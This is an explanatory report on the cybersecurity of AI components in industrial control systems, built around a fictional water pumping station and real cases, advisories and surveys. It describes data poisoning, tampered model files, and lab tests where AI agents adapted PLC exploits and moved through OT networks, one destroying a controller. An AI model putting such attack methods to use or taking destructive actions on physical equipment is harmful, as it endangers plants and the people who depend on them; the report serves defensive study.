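# Cybersecurity of AI components in industrial control systems, with access logs and regular security assessments

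## What are AI components in industrial control systems, and why do they need special protection?

An industrial control system is the set of controllers, networks and operator stations that runs a physical process, for example in a refinery, power grid or waterworks. It is the main kind of operational technology (OT), which is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. Engineers have used statistical models and some machine learning in these systems for many years. Language models and AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) came later. In this report, an *AI component* is a machine-learning model, language-model assistant or AI agent that connects to a control system, along with its supporting software.

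Problems with a component that influences valves and motors can wreck equipment, pollute a river or injure people, while the failure of an office program usually only delays business.

### From a control loop to a whole plant

A pump might have to keep the water in a main at a pressure of 4 bar. This target is called the *setpoint*. A sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. The PLC compares the reading with the setpoint, calculates a correction and sends a command to an actuator, in this case the drive that sets the pump's speed. The sensor then measures the new pressure, and the loop repeats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that such loops run continuously, with cycles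 lasting from milliseconds to minutes, and that engineers sometimes nest them so that one loop determines the setpoint of another. Anyone who can change the pump's setpoint can make it hold the wrong pressure without touching the PLC's program, because the loop works towards whatever target it is given.

Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software lets operators watch and command many controllers, often spread over a region, from a control centre. The centre polls its field sites at fixed intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds) and sends new setpoints when needed. Plants on a single site, such as refineries, use a distributed control system (DCS) for much the same job. A database called the historian stores the time-stamped measurements, which makes it an obvious source of training data for an AI model.

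Hazardous processes also have a safety instrumented system, which uses its own sensors, logic and actuators to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Engineers traditionally kept this system physically separate from the rest of the control system, with no network link between them. Some newer designs let the two communicate, which is convenient but reduces their isolation.

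Industrial control systems are usually described with the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's equipment into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. All traffic between the plant and business networks should pass through a buffer network called an industrial DMZ. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, lists typical uses of AI at each level. The table below pairs those levels with real cases from an announcement by the Japanese control-equipment maker Yokogawa (2023) and two trade reports, Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) and SC Media's *Dragos launches AI assistant for industrial control system cybersecurity* (2026). Each case is placed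 according to its function rather than from a network diagram.

| Purdue level | What is there | A real use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Field measurements of steam conditions supply a predictive model at a Texas refinery |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Yokogawa launched a reinforcement-learning service for edge controllers, small computers close to the equipment, in February 2023 |
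| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | The same refinery's operators receive early warnings of drops in steam pressure |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production management | Another model there forecasts when heater tubes will need clearing of coke, which helps to plan maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT, analysis of exported plant data | EmberAI, an assistant from the security firm Dragos, answers analysts' plain-language questions about plant equipment, vulnerabilities and network activity |

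CISA and its partners find predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This division is already becoming less strict. The refinery project, which process control engineer Thomas Klein presented and described as his introduction to large language models, has its screens in the control room.

### Three degrees of authority

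How much harm an AI component can do depends more on its authority, meaning how its output is used, than on its Purdue level, meaning its place in the control system's hierarchy. Some components only read data, some advise an operator who then decides, and a few change the process directly.

Models that only read plant data are often used for intrusion detection. In *An Experimental Study of Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection for OPC UA*, Ha, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built a detector for OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging data between industrial devices. They ran an automated warehouse on industrial PLCs over a private 5G network and sent a copy of all the traffic to separate servers. Software on those servers split the traffic into five-second windows, counted items such as packets, sessions and requests, and classified each window as normal or malicious. The team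 staged nine kinds of attack, recorded about 54 minutes of traffic for each, and reported high detection rates.

The controllers and the network in that experiment were real, but the warehouse was simulated. The team explain that research on a working plant is risky because even a minor disturbance can be costly. They also left the traffic unencrypted, and all nine attacks tried to exhaust a server's resources, so the experiment did not test for an intruder who quietly sends one well-formed command to change a setpoint. Still, the design illustrates the appeal of this degree of authority. A model that works on a copy of the traffic needs no path back to the PLCs, and if it fails, the damage comes from a missed attack or from a false alarm that somebody acts on.

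At the refinery in the table, TotalEnergies' plant in Port Arthur, Texas, AI advises the operators. The refinery began a pilot with the automation company Honeywell in October 2024 on its delayed coker, a unit that uses heat to crack heavy oil into lighter products. When steam pressure drops there, compressors can trip, and the plant may have to shut down and burn off gas. Control Global reported that the model predicted these drops 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, which gave operators time to cut the steam supply to less critical equipment. Operators had acted on at least two of its alerts. A separate tool uses past events and plant diagrams to offer guidance on alarms for more than 300 measurement points. The refinery's own experts checked and approved that guidance.

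Two of the pilot's other models each reached about 75% accuracy. The refinery saw strong potential in the heater-cleaning forecast, which matched the operators' experience. It dropped the forecast of when to switch coke drums because that decision also depends on conditions the model does not cover. Klein presented these results at Honeywell's user conference, so they are a customer's favourable account, though they include a failure.

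The best-known case of AI that changes the process is a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers could not keep the column's liquid level steady while making the most of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. ENEOS and Yokogawa replaced this manual control with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for good results. Yokogawa had developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

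The algorithm did not do its trying-out on the plant. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Engineers built a dynamic simulator from plant data, trained the model on it, and went back to training whenever they could not explain the model's behaviour or see a clear energy benefit.
2. For six months the model only made recommendations. Operators reviewed each one and typed the settings they accepted into the DCS.
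3. The model then took direct control, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on dangerous actions) stayed active, and operators could switch the model off and return to conventional control.

From January 17 to February 21, 2022, the model ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or a batch outside specification. Over the following year it coped with outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023, and by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project. All of this comes from the two companies or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. It is good evidence that a learned controller can run a difficult process for years, but not that the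 controller is secure, since the accounts deal with changing weather, feedstock and maintenance rather than an intruder who alters the model or its sensor readings.

The ENEOS model held two of the three degrees of authority. It advised for six months, then moved to control when the plant gave it permission to write to the DCS. Authority therefore depends on how a plant connects a component, and a plant can raise it with a configuration change. CISA and its partners use only two categories, passive systems that make recommendations and active systems that directly influence control. They urge caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

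### Why office security practice transfers badly

Security teams from the office side of a company are used to protecting information, where confidentiality matters a great deal and a short outage is an annoyance. For industrial plants, Ha and colleagues put availability first, then integrity, then confidentiality. NIST puts safety first, then integrity and availability together, and confidentiality last. NIST's guide states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." For example, locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible for a payroll system, but on a control-room screen it could keep an operator from stopping a pump in an emergency.

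Security weaknesses are also slow to fix. Restarting a machine may halt production, so plants schedule outages days or weeks ahead. A software patch has to wait for one of these outages, and the vendor and the plant must both test it thoroughly first. Office equipment typically lasts three to five years, while OT lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, according to NIST, so many plants have operating systems that no longer receive patches. A known weakness can therefore stay open for months, or for the rest of the equipment's life, and the plant has to protect the equipment by other means.

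A PLC may also have to respond within milliseconds every time, and may have no spare memory or computing power. Many older devices lack encryption, password protection or error logs. Security software that barely slows an office laptop can delay messages in a control system, and some vendors withdraw support if a customer installs another company's product without approval. Isolation once made up for these weaknesses, but plants are becoming less isolated as they replace proprietary equipment with ordinary network technology and remote access.

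### What AI adds

All of these constraints apply to an AI component, and so do the ordinary risks of software. The programs that support a model can have flaws, and the next section describes one in a product called LogixAI. The models themselves also create some difficulties.

An engineer can read a PLC's program, test it line by line and compare it with an approved copy. A trained model cannot be inspected this way because its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a training procedure derived from data. An attacker who can corrupt that data can change the model's behaviour without altering the software, an attack known as data poisoning. Even without tampering, the data may include too few examples of dangerous conditions, which are rare in a well-run plant. CISA and its partners list capturing safety-related edge cases as one of the difficulties of assembling good training data.

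A model that was accurate at installation can also become less accurate without an attack, through model drift. This happens when the process changes, for example because the plant replaces a pump or uses a different raw material, and no longer matches the training data. Drift isn't inevitable. The ENEOS controller kept working after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but that is evidence from one model on one column. Slow sabotage can look like drift, so an operator who is used to drift may overlook the sabotage.

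When people cannot tell why a model produced an output, they take longer to find a fault and struggle to audit the decision afterwards. The agencies call it an open question whether current tools for explaining models are good enough for OT. Language models usually have some randomness built in, so the same question may get different answers, and they sometimes produce plausible but false statements. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also worry that staff may lose the skill of running the plant by hand once they rely on a model, or may tire of its false alarms.

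AI also brings new connections, probably the most immediate change for anyone who defends a plant. A model has to receive data from the process, and its results and updates have to reach the plant. Some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need internet access to work. Each connection can give an attacker a path into equipment whose designers assumed it would be isolated. Collecting measurements in one place also creates a target, since an intruder can study them to plan a more precise attack. Readings that would otherwise be useful only briefly may also persist, in statistical form, inside a model trained on them.

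### The joint guidance of December 2025

The fullest official treatment of the subject so far is the document that supplied the table's levels. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it in collaboration with the US National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity authorities of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published it on December 3, 2025. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, and it rests on four principles:

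- Understand AI, including its particular risks, its development cycle and the training that staff need.
- Consider whether a given use in OT has a sound business case, and manage the data, the vendors and the technical integration.
- Establish governance, and test AI systems within the plant's existing security framework.
- Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that people watch the system and the process can continue without it.

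The agencies are more sceptical of AI than the wording of the second principle suggests. They want operators to check first whether an established technology would do the job. In its summary of the document, NSA (2025) advised integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

The guidance is voluntary and, by its own terms, does not override existing legal duties. A later section covers the laws that bind operators. The guidance also gives few technical settings that an engineer could copy. NIST's guide remains more detailed on the underlying control system, although it dates from September 2023. NIST began revising it in January 2026, according to its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

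### How common AI is in plants

Surveys report high adoption of industrial AI, but vendors paid for them. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report* (2026), produced with the research firm Sapio, drew on more than 1,000 respondents in 19 countries. Among companies with revenues above $100 million, 41% reported broad deployment of AI across multiple sites in their industrial operations, 20% a mature, scaled deployment, and 25% an early stage of deployment, while 14% were exploring or piloting it. These answers total 100% and none covers companies that do nothing with AI, so the survey cannot show how many plants go without it. "Industrial operations" also includes logistics and quality inspection, as well as the control of equipment.

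A second survey, by Takepoint Research, covered only AI for defending OT. The security vendors Nozomi Networks and BlastWave and the trade publication Industrial Cyber sponsored it. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reported that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning such AI, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several functions. Threat detection was the most common use, at 33.8%. AI agents were in production at 5.0% and in pilots at 16.2%.

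Neither survey counts the plants where AI directly controls a process, but there are probably few. When ENEOS adopted its controller in 2023, a market research firm that searched public sources for Yokogawa found no earlier formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. Nozomi Networks gave a more informative figure from the Takepoint survey. Only 11.9% of respondents had made a formal, reviewed inventory of the AI decisions that could directly affect the physical process, safety systems or the plant's ability to keep running, so most had yet to establish what authority their AI components have. The sponsors' interest may have coloured the results, but a seller of AI-based security has no obvious reason to want this figure to be so low, except to suggest that customers need help.

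### An example: a water pumping station

The following sections use one fictional example, a station that pumps drinking water to a small town. A PLC runs two pumps and holds the outgoing pressure at 4 bar. Operators supervise the station through SCADA from a control room several kilometres away, where a historian stores the measurements. A separate safety system stops the pumps if the pressure gets too high. It contains no AI and takes no commands from the network.

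The station has three AI components:

- **The fault-detection model** runs on a small computer beside the PLC, at level 1. It reads motor current and vibration several times a second and raises an alarm when the pattern looks abnormal. It has no permission to write to the PLC.
- **The maintenance model** works at level 3. Each night it takes the latest data from the historian and estimates how long each pump can run before it needs service. A planner uses the estimate to schedule repairs.
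- **The language-model assistant** serves the control room. It can search manuals, maintenance notes, alarms and historian data, answer questions in plain language, and propose a new setpoint, for example a lower pressure at night to reduce leakage. An operator must approve each proposal before it takes effect.

The first component is designed only to read data, and the other two only to advise. Whether that holds in practice depends on the network connections, the accounts the software uses, and how carefully a tired operator on a night shift reviews a proposal.

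## How can attackers reach an AI component, and what attacks have been seen?

An intruder could attack the pumping station's fault-detection model itself, for example by altering it so that it raises no alarm while a pump's bearing wears out. The intruder could also take over the small computer that runs the model and use its network connection to send commands to the PLC beside it. The second attack reaches the plant through the component and hardly depends on the AI, since the intruder could do the same if the computer ran any other program.

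An attack on the component can do only as much harm as the component's output can. The fault-detection model only raises alarms, so a corrupted version can miss a fault or send a technician out for nothing. An attack through the component is not limited to that output. The station gave the model no permission to write to the PLC, but if that restriction exists only in the model's own software, an intruder on the same computer can run a different program. The possible harm then depends on the network and on whether the PLC requires a password, which many older ones do not.

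### Flaws in ordinary software

A model in a plant needs other programs to fetch readings, store them and pass on the results. A flaw in one of these programs can expose the AI component even if the model is sound. This happened with LogixAI, a product that lets engineers run predictive models inside Logix industrial controllers, which is about as close to the equipment as an AI component can be.

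Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk® Analytics™ LogixAI® Exposed Redis DB* (2025) reports a flaw in versions 3.00 and 3.01 of its own LogixAI software. These versions included Redis, an open-source in-memory database that programs also use to exchange messages, with settings that were too permissive. An attacker on the plant's internal network could read sensitive data and might be able to change it.

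Rockwell found the problem during routine testing. The company disclosed it on September 9, 2025, as CVE-2025-9364 and fixed it in version 3.02. It offered no specific workaround, so customers who could not upgrade had only its general security advice. A plant that can install updates only during scheduled outages may have to rely on that advice for some time.

CIRCL's *CVE-2025-9364* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the standard scale and 8.7 on version 4.0. An attacker needed no password and no mistake by a user, but had to be on the same network as the product or a neighbouring one. The flaw was therefore of little use to a stranger on the internet, but would have helped someone who had already entered the plant's network by another route.

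These scores measure harm to the component, not to the plant. Rockwell rated the possible damage to LogixAI's data and operation as high and the damage to any other system as none, and it left the scale's optional safety rating undefined. The effect on a plant would depend on what the database held and how engineers used the predictions, and Rockwell's notice covers neither. Altered data could mislead an operator if the prediction only appeared on a screen, or might move a valve if the controller's program used the prediction to adjust it.

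Rockwell said the flaw was not on the official list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and CISA recorded no exploitation either. Both statements date from the day of disclosure, and CISA made its entry less than an hour after the record appeared. They suggest that Rockwell found the flaw before attackers did, but they are poor evidence of whether attackers exploited it in the following months, when anyone could read the notice and look for plants still running the old versions.

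One flaw in one product can't show how common such problems are. Leaving a database open is an old mistake that isn't specific to AI, and Rockwell dealt with it in the usual way, by testing the product and issuing an update.

### Stolen and shared credentials

An intruder with a valid password doesn't need a software flaw to get in. In the 2026 industrial survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation, the most frequently cited types of incident were ransomware and the compromise of credentials shared between business IT and OT, at 31% each (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). Shared credentials are dangerous because a password stolen from an office computer, perhaps with a fake email, also gives access to systems in the plant.

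AI components add to the credentials that a plant has to protect. The pumping station's maintenance model logs in to the historian every night without an operator, so its password or key has to be stored where the program can read it. Anyone who copies it gets all of the account's permissions, which may be more than the model needs. With read-only access, an intruder can study years of pressure and flow data and learn when the town depends most on the pumps. If the account can also write, the intruder can corrupt the measurements from which the model learns, which is a form of data poisoning.

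The language-model assistant has a different weak point, the operator's approval. An intruder who steals the operator's password can approve a harmful proposal, or bypass the assistant and change the setpoint directly in SCADA. The protection that human approval provides therefore depends on how well the plant secures the approvers' accounts.

### Vendors' remote access

Many plants have outside help maintaining their AI components, and a supplier may log in remotely to check a model's accuracy, retrain it or install updates. Dispel's *SANS State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025) reports that half of the incidents in the previous year's SANS survey originated from unauthorised external access. Dispel has a commercial interest in the subject, and external access covers more than suppliers' connections, but the finding suggests that remote connections deserve early attention.

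Suppliers often have more permissions than the component they maintain. The fault-detection model can't change its own alarm threshold, but an engineer who services it probably can. The same engineer might be able to replace the model or give it permission to write to the PLC. An attacker who takes over the supplier's account gains the same abilities, so limiting the component's permissions offers little protection unless someone other than the supplier controls the settings that define them. A supplier with many customers also gives an attacker a way into many plants at once. According to Muncaster, only 20% of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey had a fully functional programme for managing third-party risks.

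### Cloud links

Some AI components send plant data to a vendor's or cloud provider's computers, where the model runs, and receive its results. The plant then depends on computers it doesn't control and on every account that can reach them.

The harm again depends on what the cloud service sends back to the plant. Suppose the station's maintenance model ran in the cloud and the plant sent it a copy of the historian's data each night. An attacker in the cloud service could read that data and falsify the estimate of how long a pump will last. A planner who trusted the estimate might postpone a repair, but the PLC would operate as before. If the assistant ran in the cloud instead, the attacker could send plausible but harmful setpoint proposals, and the operator would have to spot them. If a cloud model controlled the process directly, only the plant's own limits and its safety system would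 restrict what the attacker could do to the pumps.

Plants sometimes describe a cloud link as "outbound only" even though it also carries data into the plant. The firewall blocks connections opened from outside, which helps, but when equipment inside the plant opens a connection, replies come back over it. An attacker who controls the cloud service can put harmful content in a reply. If the program that receives the reply has a flaw, the attacker may gain control of a computer inside the plant, using the AI component as a way in.

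A cloud link can also fail without an attacker, or an attacker can block it without breaking into any system. Losing the link does little harm if the plant uses the AI component for advice and its operators know how to work without it. It does more harm if operators have come to rely on the component or if the component controls equipment directly.

### Tampered models and updates

A trained model usually arrives at a plant as a file, often with third-party software libraries. An attacker who can alter the file at the vendor, in an online repository or on the way to the plant can reach the component without breaking into the plant.

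Some formats for storing models, including Python's widely used pickle format, can run program code when a computer opens the file. An attacker can hide malicious code in such a file to gain access to that computer and whatever its network connections reach. The model may still make good predictions, so users may have no reason to suspect the file.

The attacker can instead change the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, without altering the code. A fault-detection model might then work normally but fail to flag one particular vibration pattern. Engineers could detect the change by comparing the model with an approved copy, but this would not show them how the altered model will behave. Tests on ordinary data may not reveal a fault that appears only in unusual conditions.

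A digital signature lets the plant check that a file came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it since signing. It offers no protection if an attacker changed the model before the vendor signed it. Plants may face this risk more often with models than with controller programs, because model drift gives them a reason to retrain and replace models regularly.

Limits outside the model restrict the damage even if the tampering succeeds. At the ENEOS distillation column, an altered model might waste steam or spoil a batch, but the attacker would also have to defeat the rule-based limits and the interlocks to do anything worse. This holds only if the attacker can't use the altered model file to take over the computer that enforces the limits.

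### What plants report

Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports on a SANS survey of attacks on industrial systems in general. Of the 696 practitioners surveyed, 34% reported an incident that affected their control systems or other OT in the previous 12 months. This was up from 22% in 2025, the largest single-year rise SANS has recorded. Zorz describes the new rate as 1.7 times the 2025 rate, but 34% is closer to 1.5 times 22%. Of the incidents, 72% caused downtime at a facility or in a system.

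The share of respondents who said an incident had affected safety rose from 8% to 13%, and the share reporting stolen intellectual property rose from 6% to 31%, Muncaster found. Defenders caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in both 2024 and 2025. Only 15% of respondents said that their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without their central systems, and 40% didn't know.

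It is hard to tell how much of the one-year rise is real. The 2025 survey had just over 330 respondents, according to Dragos' *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* (2025), so the sample roughly doubled, and a different mix of companies could explain some of the change. The downtime figure also has no exact counterpart in the earlier survey, where OPSWAT's *SANS ICS/OT Cybersecurity Report* says 40.3% of incidents caused "operational disruption", which may not mean the same thing as downtime. SANS (2026) also had commercial sponsors, some of whom may benefit from alarming results.

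Other surveys give quite different rates. *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators* (2026), from the security company Claroty, reports that 58% of the 2,000 business and technology leaders surveyed said a cyberattack had affected their operational environments within the past year. The two surveys had different respondents and questions. Together they support the claim that such incidents are common, but neither gives a reliable rate for plants as a whole.

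Press accounts of the SANS survey don't separate out incidents that involved AI components, but they report that a third of respondents were deploying AI or automation to make up for possible staff shortages. The most common use was detecting threats and abnormal behaviour in real time. A detection tool may only read data, but it often receives data from many parts of the plant, which makes the computer it runs on an attractive target for intruders.

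### AI-written tools against Siemens controllers

AI appears in the threat record more clearly as a tool for attackers than as a target. On August 19, 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI to write tools against Siemens S7 controllers, which are widely used. Their warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes how the attackers use public scanning services to find PLCs that are open to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. Some of these devices still have default passwords or almost no access control. The attackers then run AI-generated scripts that can read and change a controller's memory, configuration and program.

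The most frequent targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial facilities. The affected models include a series of safety controllers, so a plant can't assume its safety equipment is protected from these attacks. The agencies think the attackers are probably exploring particular facilities and refining their tools so they can disrupt operations later. They don't name the attackers or any victim, and the harms they list are possible, not reported. They also don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts.

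The scripts target ordinary PLCs, but they pose as legitimate monitoring tools, and many AI components are monitoring tools that read data from controllers automatically and at all hours. The agencies tell defenders to look for unauthorised monitoring software and for connection patterns that suggest an automated script instead of a human operator. In a plant with several AI components, the plant's own equipment will produce such patterns every day, so staff need to know exactly which computers should be reading which controllers to pick out a malicious script.

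The agencies also warn that companies whose suppliers or integrators have remote access may not realise that their PLCs are exposed. Benny Czarny, founder of the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI makes such scripts easier to write, but that the main lesson is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems (*ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*, 2026). OPSWAT sells security products, but the agencies give much the same advice. They want plants to take PLCs off the internet, install critical patches and strengthen access controls.

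Attackers have already caused disruption with unsophisticated methods. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* describes a series of attacks in which attackers changed the network addresses of internet-exposed PLCs in US water systems and set passwords on them. Several water companies could no longer see the connected equipment, and in some cases the equipment shut down. Infosecurity Magazine links reports of attacks on water systems in several states to suspected Iranian state-backed hackers. An AI component that depended on one of those controllers would have lost its data when the operators did.

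AI can also help an intruder move from office computers towards a plant. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attack on a water utility by someone who had not previously aimed to target OT. Commercial AI tools helped the intruder recognise the utility's OT environment and work out a viable way to reach it. Companies have sometimes relied on ordinary office hackers not recognising or understanding industrial equipment, and the Dragos investigation suggests that this obscurity now offers less protection.

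### Laboratory tests of AI as an attacker

Two laboratory tests give a better idea of what AI can add to an attack on industrial equipment. In one, researchers at the security firm Forescout gave a difficult task to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They already had a working attack that ran their own code on one model of PLC made by WAGO, and they wanted the agent to adapt it to a similar model. They gave it the original attack, the second controller's built-in software and a real controller for testing its attempts.

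The agent succeeded, but with a lot of help. It spent much of its time on false leads, and the researchers had to switch to a different model, point it to the relevant part of the software and help it analyse the code. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes of session time, spread over several days, and cost $535.74. Once the agent had overcome the main obstacle, it produced two working versions in 12 minutes. The researchers then asked it to turn the attack into a lasting means of control. One attempt wrote to the wrong part of memory and destroyed the PLC.

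Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and without damaging the PLC. The test also covered only one attack on one new target, and the team started with an attack that already worked. However, a newer model might need much less help. The final stage used Claude Opus 4.6, not one of the frontier models, such as Mythos, that Forescout says are finding flaws at scale.

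The destroyed controller may matter more to plant owners than the successful attack. Forescout sees a more immediate risk in an authorised agent taking the wrong action on a physical system than in an agent deciding to attack one. An AI component with permission to change a controller could do similar damage by mistake, without an intruder.

The consulting firm Booz Allen reported that AI models performed much more fluently in a test in its isolated OT laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. They found their way through industrial systems that were new to them, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised point at the edge of the network to the industrial control network.

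The 16 minutes do not include the initial break-in at the edge of the network. An isolated laboratory also differs from a working plant, although Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* says the firm's lab replicates real-world equipment and software. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since its products include Vellox Labs Guile, which ExecutiveBiz says plants false cues in a network to lead attackers' AI away from important systems. The result may still be sound, but the time shouldn't be read as a forecast for any particular plant.

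The two tests involved very different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to differ on how much help AI needs. Forescout's agent had to adapt low-level code for a device that gave it almost no information about why an attempt had failed. Booz Allen's models had to find a way through a network and operate what they found there. The second ability is probably the more pressing danger for most plants because it uses connections that already exist. An assistant that can reach both office documents and SCADA would be useful to an attacker moving through a network this way.

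Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, to look for weaknesses before an attacker does.

### Has anyone attacked an AI component in a working plant?

None of the advisories, surveys and case reports above describes a confirmed attack on an AI component in a working plant. In the attacks they describe that involve AI, the attackers used it as a tool. LogixAI had a serious flaw, but nobody is known to have been attacked through it.

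This may be because few AI components control equipment directly. An attacker who wants to stop a pump has little reason to manipulate a model when they can use an exposed PLC with a default password. Forescout similarly says its own technique is likely to remain less attractive than easier alternatives for now. As plants give AI components more authority, attackers could have more reason to target them.

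But an attack could also have gone unnoticed. Only 13% of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey claimed full visibility of an attack's progress across their IT and OT. In the 2025 survey, according to Dispel, visibility fell sharply at remote sites and at Purdue levels 2 and 3, where many predictive models work. SANS notes that Dragos also found that gaps in visibility and weak separation between networks were widespread in 2026. According to the Takepoint survey, most companies also lack a formal inventory of the AI decisions that could affect their process, so they would struggle to report an attack on a component they have not listed.

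Operators could miss an attack of this kind even if they monitor the plant's network closely. If someone altered the pumping station's maintenance model so that it overestimated the life of a pump, the pump would fail earlier than expected. The crew would replace it, and the engineers would probably attribute the bad estimate to model drift. Staff would record the incident as a worn bearing unless someone compared the model with an approved copy.

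## How can bad data mislead a predictive model?

The pumping station's maintenance model could overestimate a pump's life even if nobody had tampered with the model. It relies on readings stored in the historian, so a worn sensor can cause the same error as an intruder who edits those readings. The models that plants use to detect faults and intrusions have the same weakness.

### From a reading to an alarm

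A typical detector compares what a sensor reports with what a model predicted. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, describe the usual sequence:

1. The model predicts a reading from recent data, often from many sensors at once.
2. The software subtracts the prediction from the measured value. The difference is called the *residual*.
3. A scoring rule turns the residuals into a single score, and the software raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

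Suppose the station's fault-detection model also monitors the tank that supplies the pumps, and an alarm sounds when the residual, the difference between the measured and predicted levels, exceeds 0.2 m. The model predicts a level of 3.0 m from the station's other readings. A sensor reading of 3.1 m gives a residual of 0.1 m and no alarm, while a reading of 3.3 m gives a residual of 0.3 m and triggers the alarm. Engineers usually choose the threshold from a period of normal operation, for example so that the residual stays below it for 99% of normal readings.

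An alarm shows only that the reading and the prediction disagree. The tank may be leaking, the sensor may be faulty, the model may be out of date, or someone may have changed the reading. The absence of an alarm proves even less, because if the reported level matches the prediction, the residual is zero however little water the tank holds. The best-known case of false readings hiding damage is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (Malikussaid and Sutiyo, 2025) notes that Stuxnet replayed normal data to the operators while the damage was happening.

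Modern detectors can still miss bad data. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) compared 11 detectors on recordings from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium and from a simulated chemical plant. On both processes, even the best detectors missed almost every case in which old readings replaced live ones.

Detectors that watch network traffic are limited in a similar way. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) tested one on real traffic in a protocol that power grids use for remote control. The detector caught 87% to 98% of the activity in attacks that changed the structure of the traffic, such as which devices communicate and how often, but only 11% to 35% in attacks that changed the reported values. It read the message headers, and the values are in the body, so a better model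 of the same headers would not have helped much.

### Four problems that look alike

A large residual, or a suspiciously small one, can have several causes. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 101 studies, classifies attacks on industrial AI partly by when they happen. Poisoning happens before or during training, while other attacks manipulate the inputs of a trained model. Plants also have to deal with sensor faults and model drift, which can happen without an attacker.

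| Problem | What has gone wrong | Example at the tank | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The instrument | Deposits make the level sensor read high | Clean, recalibrate or replace the sensor |
| False readings at run time | The data on its way to a sound model | An intruder makes a falling level look steady | Remove the intruder and restore a trusted source of readings |
| Data poisoning | The training data, and so the model | Someone edits old historian records so that dangerously low levels look normal | Discard the model and retrain it on clean data |
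| Model drift | Nothing in the data, but the process has changed | A larger pump empties the tank faster than the model predicts | Retrain the model on new data |

Retraining on recent data is the right remedy for only one of the four problems, drift. If engineers mistake a sensor fault for drift and retrain the model on the bad readings, it will treat those readings as normal even after the sensor is repaired.

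Poisoning can also happen by accident. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that attack records can end up in an archive of "normal" operation because of a missing label, a misaligned time window or carelessly merged files. After a plant recovers from an intrusion, its operators could unknowingly train their next model on data from that intrusion.

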